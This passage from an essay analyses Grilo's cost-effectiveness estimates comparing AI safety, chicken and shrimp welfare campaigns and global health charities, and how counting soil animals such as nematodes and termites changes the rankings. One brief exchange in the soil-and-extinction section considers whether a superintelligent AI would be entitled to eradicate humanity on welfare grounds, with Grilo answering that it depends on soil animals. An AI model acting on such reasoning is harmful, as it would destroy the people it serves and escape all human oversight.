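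The bar is the weak input here, because it reflects what funders hope to achieve and nobody has measured whether a grant meets it. One bar for Open Philanthropy's grants, which the funder meant to be conservative, was $200 trillion per world saved, 43 times the median in Grilo's collection. At that price, AI safety would do a fifth as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities, and the exponent would have to reach about 1.5 before AI safety overtook cage-free campaigns.

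The median bar is also incompatible with Grilo's view of the risk. If each dollar removed 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ of risk, $4.6 million would eliminate all the extinction risk he estimated for the next decade. Anyone who considers the bar realistic has to believe the risk is much higher than he does.

### The next few generations

Counting only people alive today ignores their children and grandchildren. In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy compared existential-risk projects with other causes over the next 120 to 180 years, giving no weight to people who live later. She modelled 12 versions of a $100 million project, varying its chance of having any effect, its chance of backfiring and the amount of risk it removed if it worked. She judged three versions implausible because they were expected to remove more than 0.5 percentage points of risk per billion dollars.

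Duffy's threshold was 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. A project that removed more than this was at least ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation. Grilo's median bar is equivalent to about 2.2 basis points per billion, which is above Duffy's threshold.

With welfare ranges close to Rethink Priorities' published ones, Duffy estimated that cage-free campaigns avert 1,132 DALYs per $1,000. The nine projects she did not rule out as implausible avert between 13 and 844. When she reduced the hens' range to between 0.01 and 0.04, assuming sentience, the estimate for cage-free campaigns fell to 73, behind seven of the nine projects. When she reduced the shrimp's range to between 0.001 and 0.01, the estimate for a hypothetical programme to reduce ammonia on shrimp farms fell from 1,471 to 18.5, about level with the malaria charity's 19.1.

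Duffy treated any difference smaller than tenfold as a tie. By that standard, cage-free campaigns tie with the better projects under the published ranges. Under the lower ranges, only the two strongest of the nine projects clearly beat the campaigns. Changing the ranges therefore affects the comparison, but it doesn't reverse a clear win for either side.

Her horizon also makes AI safety look better than the previous comparison did. Counting about 150 years of a full population, instead of 51 years for each person alive, roughly triples the value of averting extinction, which lowers the exponent at which AI safety overtakes cage-free campaigns from 0.85 to about 0.67.

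The shrimp estimates depend heavily on inputs other than the welfare range. Duffy estimated that stunning shrimp averts 38 DALYs per $1,000, even with a mean welfare range well above the median that Grilo used. Grilo's estimate is about 17,000 times as high.

The comparison also depended on the donor's attitude to risk. For a donor even slightly averse to doing harm or making no difference, the projects with a 45% chance of backfiring were worse than doing nothing. A donor who mainly wanted to avoid the worst outcomes, such as extinction, would value existential-risk work more, though cage-free campaigns still compared well with most of the plausible projects.

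None of these figures includes what surviving humans do to animals. In a comment on Duffy's report, Grilo estimated that the suffering of farmed animals worldwide is 4.64 times as large as the happiness of all humans. If that is right, and farming stays as it is, keeping humanity alive for another decade does more harm than good over that decade, and animal welfare beats AI safety however little AI safety costs. A high welfare range for chickens therefore weakens the case for AI safety in two ways, by making the campaigns more valuable and by increasing the harm that comes with human survival. Most AI safety donors would reply that the main reason to prevent extinction is the value of the much more distant future.

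### An astronomically large future

To illustrate that view, Grilo took published estimates of how many lives the future could hold, which range from 10²³ to 10⁵⁴, and assumed that every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely. This gives a mean of 1.4 × 10⁵² lives. Multiplying this mean by the median bar gives 3 × 10³⁹ lives saved per dollar.

No welfare range up to 1 would raise animal welfare to this level. If shrimp had the full human range, stunning them would be equivalent to saving about 400 human lives per dollar, by Grilo's estimate. Cage-free campaigns would save the equivalent of about a quarter of a life per dollar. Even his smallest estimate of future lives, 10²³, would put AI safety at about 20 billion lives per dollar. Grilo accepts that his low estimate of extinction risk is not nearly low enough to offset numbers this large.

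Grilo therefore needs a separate argument. The calculation assumes that removing a given amount of extinction risk raises the expected value of the future in the same proportion. Grilo thinks that the probability taken away from extinction goes almost entirely to futures that are only slightly better, such as one in which the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049, and that the chance of an astronomically good future barely changes. He compares this to a pen missing from a desk, which is far more likely to be elsewhere in the house than on Mars.

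For illustration, Grilo supposed that the change in probability shrinks exponentially as a future's value, v, rises. The contribution of each future is then proportional to v × e⁻ᵛ, which is effectively zero at 10⁵² lives. But v is a number of lives, so the change in probability shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with each additional life. Taken literally, this means that preventing extinction would hardly raise the chance of a future with a hundred more lives, let alone save the 8 billion people alive now. Grilo said he had no strong view on the exact shape of the decline, but his conclusion depends on that shape.

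The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that medical care at birth takes up about a millionth of a person's life and can still add decades to it. He suggested that humanity might be at a similarly dangerous early stage. Grilo replied that his argument depends on the numbers, because the people directly affected by extinction next year account for a vastly smaller share of the future's value than a birth does of a life. He also asked for an example of an intervention whose measured effect on welfare lasts more than a few centuries. Cotton-Barratt answered that people are very bad at measuring such effects, so the lack of examples is little evidence against them, and accused Grilo of "dogmatically sticking with the prior".

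Another commenter, Dan Keys, asked readers to imagine many civilisations at humanity's stage. Some will flourish on an enormous scale, including some that narrowly escaped extinction. Others will be just like the ones that narrowly escaped, except that the disaster hit them. Keys argued that saving a random one of the civilisations that were hit would be astronomically valuable unless they are vanishingly rare, and Grilo replied that they are.

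A commenter named Toby pointed out that if reducing the risk of extinction in 2025 leaves the chance of reaching the far future unchanged, it must raise the risk in later years, even given that humanity survives 2025. Asked whether he was claiming this, Grilo said, "Yes, I think so." He explained that he didn't expect people to get worse at preventing disasters, but thought postponing extinction by a year was much easier than securing an enormous future. That may be true of some interventions, but it is hard to see why it would hold for a danger that comes only once, as many people believe the arrival of very powerful AI would.

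Grilo later made a similar argument with a gentler curve. Dickens (2025), in *Don't treat probabilities less than 0.5 as if they're 0*, had complained that people dismiss both AI risk and shrimp welfare because of arguments they can't be sure of. Grilo replied by supposing that the probability of achieving a benefit of size b is proportional to b^−(1+α), where α > 0. Multiplying by b gives b^−α, which falls as b grows, and he concluded that astronomical benefits contribute almost nothing. This follows only if α is greater than 1. If α is 0.5, each tenfold range of benefits adds about three times as much expected value as the one before, because the range is ten times as wide while b^−α falls only about threefold, so the largest benefits dominate the total.

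His argument was stronger when he contrasted this with work on shrimp. If a charity learns to stun twice as many shrimp per dollar, the chance that shrimp can suffer intensely doesn't fall, so the expected benefit per dollar doubles. But we may well be less likely to bring about a future with 10⁵² lives than a small one.

Toby agreed with Grilo that preventing extinction is probably not astronomically cost-effective, but for a different reason. If every century carries a substantial risk of extinction, humanity is unlikely to last long even if it survives the present danger, so the future is worth much less in expectation than 10⁵² lives. Defending that figure requires arguing that the risk is high now and will fall to almost nothing if humanity gets through the present period. Toby's objection seems better than Grilo's because it doesn't require success now to make later extinction more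 likely. Grilo did not adopt it, and maintained that the future is astronomically valuable but that no intervention is astronomically cost-effective.

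## What happens when the figures are extended to soil animals?

The comparisons so far counted only the hens, shrimp or people that a charity sets out to help. In May 2025 Grilo began to count other animals affected by the charity's work. *Chicken welfare reforms may be beneficial or harmful* (Grilo, 2025) considers the land used to grow chicken feed. Slower-growing broilers and cage-free hens need more feed per kilogram of meat or eggs. Growing that feed takes more land, which affects how many ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes (tiny worms) live in the soil. Grilo estimated that the effect on wild arthropods, the group that includes insects and mites, was 46.2 times the benefit to the chickens for broiler reforms and 3.39 times for cage-free reforms, but he could not say whether that effect was good or bad.

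Health charities affect soil animals too, because the people they save go on eating.

### From farmland to nematodes

In August 2025 Grilo worked this out for several interventions, using his neuron exponent of 0.5. For GiveWell's top charities the steps are:

1. A dollar adds about 137 square metres of farmland for a year.
2. A square metre of the land it replaces holds 4.88 million soil animals, and a square metre of farmland holds 0.95 million. The difference is 3.93 million, of which about 3.85 million are nematodes.
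3. A typical soil nematode has around 240 neurons and a human has 86 billion. The square root of the ratio gives the nematode a welfare range of 0.000053.
4. Grilo assumed that soil animals have bad lives, with average welfare at −25% of that of a fully happy member of the species. A year of nematode life is then worth −0.000013 QALYs.
5. Having 3.85 million fewer nematodes for a year gains about 51 QALYs. The other soil animals raise this to 54.8 per square metre, and multiplying by 137 gives 7,500 QALYs per dollar.

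The people the charities help gain 0.0123 QALYs from the same dollar, about 610,000 times less. On these assumptions, the nematodes under one square metre of uncultivated land suffer enough each year to offset about 63 years of healthy human life.

The table gives the August results. The High Impact Philanthropy Fund supports policies such as taxes on sugary drinks.

| Intervention | Extra farmland per dollar (m² for a year) | QALYs per dollar, target beneficiaries | QALYs per dollar, soil animals |
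|---|---|---|---|
| High Impact Philanthropy Fund | 1,290 | 0.148 | 70,600 |
| GiveWell's top charities | 137 | 0.0123 | 7,500 |
| Broiler campaigns | 94 | 0.255 | 4,600 |
| Buying beef | 52 | 0.00008 | 2,630 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 16 | 0.701 | 803 |
| Shrimp stunning | none assumed | 20.6 | none assumed |

The ranking now follows the amount of farmland almost exactly. GiveWell's charities, which had trailed cage-free campaigns by a factor of 57, now beat them by a factor of nine, and buying beef beats them by a factor of three.

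If soil animals have good lives, every figure in the last column becomes negative. Shrimp stunning is then the only intervention in the table that does any good, and the health fund does the most harm. Grilo said he could easily imagine nematodes having positive lives. In June, *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* had estimated the probability of negative lives at 58.7% for nematodes, 55.8% for mites and 55.0% for springtails. That post took its welfare estimates from Google's Gemini model. A reader who put the same question to ChatGPT got positive estimates for all three. Grilo replied that he had little trust in anyone's estimates here, and that any negative value not very close to zero would lead to similar conclusions.

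The number of nematodes is also in doubt. Grilo had inferred it from counts of soil arthropods, assuming 48.9 nematodes per arthropod everywhere. He later found studies of nematodes themselves, which left it unclear whether farmland has fewer of them than wild land. The benefit therefore depends on two uncertain signs, and it becomes a harm if just one of them is wrong.

In Grilo's estimates, chicken campaigns still do more harm than good when the smallest animals are left out. He repeated the calculation counting only ants and termites, with an exponent of 0.19, which roughly reproduces the welfare ranges in Fischer's book. Cage-free campaigns then harmed soil animals 20 times as much as they helped hens, and broiler campaigns did 321 times as much harm as good, because in his data the new cropland had more termites than the land it replaced.

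### Does the method apply to nematodes?

In *Debate* (13 July 2025), Grilo said that Ambitious Impact, Animal Charity Evaluators, the Animal Welfare Fund and Rethink Priorities, all of which use Rethink Priorities' 2023 welfare ranges, should count soil animals or explain publicly why they don't. He estimated that soil animals gain 28.2 times as much as hens from cage-free campaigns, 444 times as much as broilers from broiler campaigns, and 87,600 times as much as people from GiveWell's top charities. These estimates used a lower welfare range for nematodes than his August ones.

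He based the challenge on consistency. Rethink Priorities had published a welfare range for silkworms, which it thought were 8.2% likely to be sentient. Its working estimate for nematodes was 6.8%. He argued that anyone who counts an animal with an 8.2% chance of sentience needs a reason to ignore one with a 6.8% chance.

Fischer replied that the team built its models for animals with good evidence of sentience, and that "you shouldn't apply the model beyond that". Duffy added that the method doesn't suit organisms without a complex brain or nervous system. She said the 6.8% was based partly on an assessment that called nematodes "probably not sentient". She had read this as a 10% to 35% probability of sentience, which she now called "an off-the-cuff judgment". The other assessors had given less than 1% and less than 2%.

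Grilo thought 6.8% was too low. He quoted a 2024 article in which Andrews argues that nematodes have pain receptors, integrated brain regions, responses to painkillers and sophisticated learning. Under a well-known set of criteria for sentience, these would be substantial evidence. He also asked what made silkworms different. Duffy answered that Fischer had meant the method to extend no further than adult insects, and had included juveniles only to see what the models implied. The book dropped juveniles partly for this reason.

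That answer is largely a concession on consistency, since it removes both silkworms and nematodes. It also means organisations still using the 2023 silkworm figure are relying on a number its authors no longer defend. But it doesn't support any particular figure for nematodes.

Laing, who opposed counting soil animals, nevertheless agreed with part of Grilo's criticism of the method. He said that any creature with pain-averse behaviour, even simple withdrawal, "is guaranteed a highish welfare range". Fischer disagreed, because several of the models require many traits before they produce a high score. He gave an example. Suppose nematodes have a 0.5% chance of being sentient and a "Likely Yes" on five of 80 traits. Their sentience-adjusted welfare range is then:

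0.005 × 0.875 × 5/80 ≈ 0.00027

Laing asked why Fischer had used 0.5% when the project's own figure was 6.8%, which would give 0.0037 instead of 0.00027. Grilo pointed out that even 0.00027 was about 40 times his own estimate for nematodes. Duffy replied that the figure was only an illustration, and that it would seem high only to someone willing to multiply very small numbers by very big ones and act on the result.

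Fischer and Duffy are right that Fischer's example of 0.00027 is far below anything they published for a farmed animal, but it is still more than 800 times what Grilo needs. With his August assumptions about land and bad lives, and a welfare range of 0.332 for chickens, a cage-free campaign's effects on nematodes outweigh its effects on hens whenever the nematodes' welfare range is above about 0.0000003. Laing put the chance that nematodes are sentient below one in 10,000, but putting exactly one in 10,000 into Fischer's formula would still give a welfare range 17 times the break-even value. Correcting the 6.8% therefore doesn't settle the matter. Someone who wants to ignore nematodes has to reject the multiplication itself, or doubt that anyone knows whether the campaign helps or harms them.

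### Tiny probabilities and absurd conclusions

Some readers accepted Grilo's reasoning. Ariel Simnegar thought the only argument against counting soil animals was that doing so might put off the public. Will Aldred was puzzled that animal advocates discussed wild animals so little, since cattle farming might be good on balance once its effects on them are counted. A commenter called Hazo found the case convincing and suspected that any error in it lay in utilitarianism or expected-value reasoning generally. Laing himself agreed that an organisation using Rethink Priorities' ranges should give at least a line of explanation if it leaves out small creatures.

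Several critics attacked the expected-value reasoning by comparing it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward later. However little you believe the stranger, a large enough promise gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value. Most people conclude that something is wrong with this reasoning. Laing said that a 7% chance of sentience was high enough for him to take seriously, but that nematodes fell below his threshold. Duffy also thought the probability for nematodes was too low.

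Grilo replied that people wear seat belts even though the chance of dying in a crash is about 2.7 in a billion per kilometre. Dickens added that the usual reasons for refusing the mugger don't apply to worms, because no one is making a threat. Those reasons are that ignoring threats can be a good strategy and that an extravagant threat is evidence that the mugger is lying. Tristan Katz answered Grilo that most people didn't think seat belts important until policymakers learned of the large number of casualties and introduced laws and information campaigns. This is a good reply, since a driver knows that a belt helps in a crash, but a donor doesn't know whether fewer nematodes is a good outcome. Katz did change his mind about the probability after finding more evidence on nematodes than he expected.

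Fischer had also noted that people can use the welfare ranges without maximising expected value. Grilo answered that soil animals would still dominate even if someone gave his version of utilitarianism only 10% weight. Duffy rejected that way of combining moral theories because the theory on which the stakes are largest would determine the result, which is the same problem as in the mugging.

Henry Howard argued by reductio that if nematodes count, every question about human welfare becomes trivial beside them, and we must either destroy ourselves or reorganise society around worms. Grilo told other critics that he knew of no villainous action his view recommends in practice, and that it recommended giving to GiveWell. David Mathers thought this dodged the question of what he would do if circumstances changed. Grilo said he would accept even the killing of everyone if his theory implied it,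 but that anyone with so much power would have better ways to increase welfare. Mathers did not believe Grilo would act on this. Grilo's point about practice limits what follows from his theory today, but it doesn't make the theory more plausible to someone who finds its implications monstrous.

### What the soil implies for human extinction

On the first day of the debate, a reader asked whether a superintelligent AI would be entitled to eradicate humanity if it judged human existence bad on balance. Grilo answered that this would depend on the effect on soil animals, and that human extinction would harm them by reducing farmland.

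Averting extinction would then help soil animals, which favours AI safety. At the median funding bar, AI safety work averts 0.089 DALYs per dollar among people alive today. If each person kept alive uses as much farmland as each person saved by GiveWell's charities, every DALY averted yields about 610,000 QALYs for soil animals. On Grilo's own assumptions about soil in 2025, AI safety work that meets the bar therefore yields about 54,000 QALYs per dollar for soil animals, against 4,600 for broiler campaigns and 803 for cage-free campaigns.

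Including soil animals greatly raises the estimated value of preventing human extinction relative to cage-free campaigns, even at Grilo's tiny estimate of the risk. At an exponent of 0.5, eliminating that risk for a decade would do as much good as $580,000 of cage-free campaigns if only target beneficiaries count, and as much as about $310 million if soil animals are included. The suffering of farmed animals, which made human survival look harmful in his earlier estimate, is negligible compared with the effect on soil animals.

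But if soil animals have good lives, or if farmland holds more of them, preventing extinction does harm on the same scale. Effects on soil animals therefore make the near-term value of AI safety as uncertain as that of chicken campaigns, and give no firm reason to favor either cause.

### Not knowing the sign

Michael St Jules hesitated for a different reason. He took small invertebrates seriously, and thought that anyone who counts farmed insect larvae should probably count mites and springtails to a similar degree. But he didn't know whether growing crops increases or reduces invertebrate suffering. Although farmland may hold fewer invertebrates, pesticides may kill them more slowly and painfully than natural causes would, which could cancel the benefit of having fewer. He was more confident that grazing cattle reduces invertebrate suffering.

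In an exchange about the June estimates, Grilo asked St Jules why a 58.7% chance of negative lives was too low to act on if 70% would be enough. St Jules answered that there is no such threshold. When the evidence is this speculative, he would use a range of probabilities, say 40% to 70%, instead of a single figure. Because that range includes 50%, it doesn't show whether reducing the population is good or bad.

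Grilo answered this kind of doubt by arguing that an uncertain effect can't be ignored merely because it might go either way. He imagined a programme that is certain to give farmed animals 1 QALY, but has a 30% chance of reducing nematodes' welfare by 1,000 QALYs and a 20% chance of increasing it by 1,000. The expected loss to nematodes is 100 QALYs, so the programme does harm overall in expectation. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends entirely on the gap between 30% and 20%, which a donor would have to justify to defend the conclusion.

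The economist Stijn Bruers argued that a nematode's welfare may be neither definitely positive nor definitely negative. He said he would be indifferent between not existing for a month and living a neutral month, and would still be indifferent if a piece of chocolate were added to that month. If a nematode's whole welfare range fits inside this band of indifference, no life it could have is clearly better or worse than none. Grilo compared this to weighing a feather on a scale built for elephants, which reads zero even though the feather has mass. Bruers replied that there is no unique zero point, so a better instrument wouldn't find one. He also conceded that insects might fall inside the band, so his argument could exclude some farmed animals as well.

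### How Grilo's view changed

Grilo's August post had recommended the High Impact Philanthropy Fund. A reader objected that, because the results were so sensitive to a few unknowns, the option with the highest estimate was unlikely to be a better use of money than research or waiting. Grilo agreed that research would be better but knew of no project to fund. He had asked three organisations about it and offered $3,000 of his own money. After reading the studies of nematode numbers, he wrote that it no longer made sense to recommend global health charities for their effect on soil animals.

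In November he turned to ants and termites, to which some of the objections about nematodes don't apply. In *Prioritise soil animals over farmed invertebrates?*, Grilo (2025) calculated that ants and termites outnumber farmed shrimp 652,000 to one, and noted that projects for soil animals receive far less money than those for farmed invertebrates.

He developed the point on 23 March 2026 in *Chicken welfare reforms may impact soil ants and termites*. Fischer's book gives chickens 5.48 times the welfare range of black soldier flies, and an ant has roughly as many neurons as a fruit fly. Grilo estimated that, for each extra year of chicken life under better conditions, the change in cropland affects at least 364 years of ant life and 2,280 years of termite life. If the book's figures are right, the effect on these insects should therefore be much larger than the effect on chickens. Duffy's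 objection about brainless or nearly brainless organisms is weaker here, because the book covers insects.

In the same post, Grilo also revised his estimate of how chicken reforms affect cropland. Better conditions make chicken and eggs more expensive, so people buy less. He suspected that this would reduce cropland overall, which changed the sign of the effect again. He put the decrease at about 11% of the increase he had first estimated for broiler reforms and 83% for hen reforms.

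By then he was "more agnostic" about whether soil animals outweigh chickens, because he now accepted exponents up to 2. In a 2026 comment, he estimated that across that range, the effect of GiveWell's charities on soil animals is from 0.00001 times to 10.9 billion times their effect on people. He also said there that he preferred an exponent of 1, up from 0.5 the year before.

A high exponent doesn't restore the original case for chickens. In the August estimates, hens outweigh soil animals only at exponents just above 1 or higher. At those exponents, cage-free campaigns rank below AI safety at the median bar, even if only target beneficiaries count. For broiler campaigns, an exponent high enough to make soil animals negligible puts GiveWell's charities ahead, as well as AI safety. To keep the old ranking, a donor needs a reason to discount worms and ants that doesn't also discount chickens,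 such as a threshold for sentience.

In another 2026 post, Grilo set out what it would take to be sure of helping. If N animals have average welfare w, their total welfare is N × w, and it changes by:

w × ΔN + N × Δw + ΔN × Δw

All three terms are sure to be positive only if the animals start with good lives, become more numerous and live better. Grilo applied these three conditions to three groups (ants and termites, springtails and mites, and nematodes), making nine in total. He thought that expanding farmland does not reliably meet any of them. He recommended the Arthropoda Foundation, which funds research on invertebrate welfare. On 20 May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations between global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Grilo has continued to ask the organisation why it leaves ants and termites out of its comparisons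 between causes.

In comments online by 22 October 2026, Grilo wrote that he had "little idea" whether chicken welfare reforms increase or decrease welfare, and he was also unsure about shrimp stunning. He was responding to a reader who still cited his old estimate that broiler campaigns were about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. The Good Food Institute promotes alternatives to meat and so reduces farmland, and he put the chance that it increases animal welfare at 50.7% to 50.8%, for exponents from 0 to 0.95. He prefers work that reduces uncertainty about soil animals and about comparisons between species. If he trusted the book's welfare ranges and had to leave research aside, he would still try to help soil animals by changing the amount of farmland.

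It is unclear how much that work can achieve. *Chicken welfare reforms may impact soil ants and termites* describes progress on comparing species as difficult but necessary. In the 2025 debate, Bruers said that he could not think of a research method that would show whether a nematode's life is good or bad, and that he did not expect a solution for decades.
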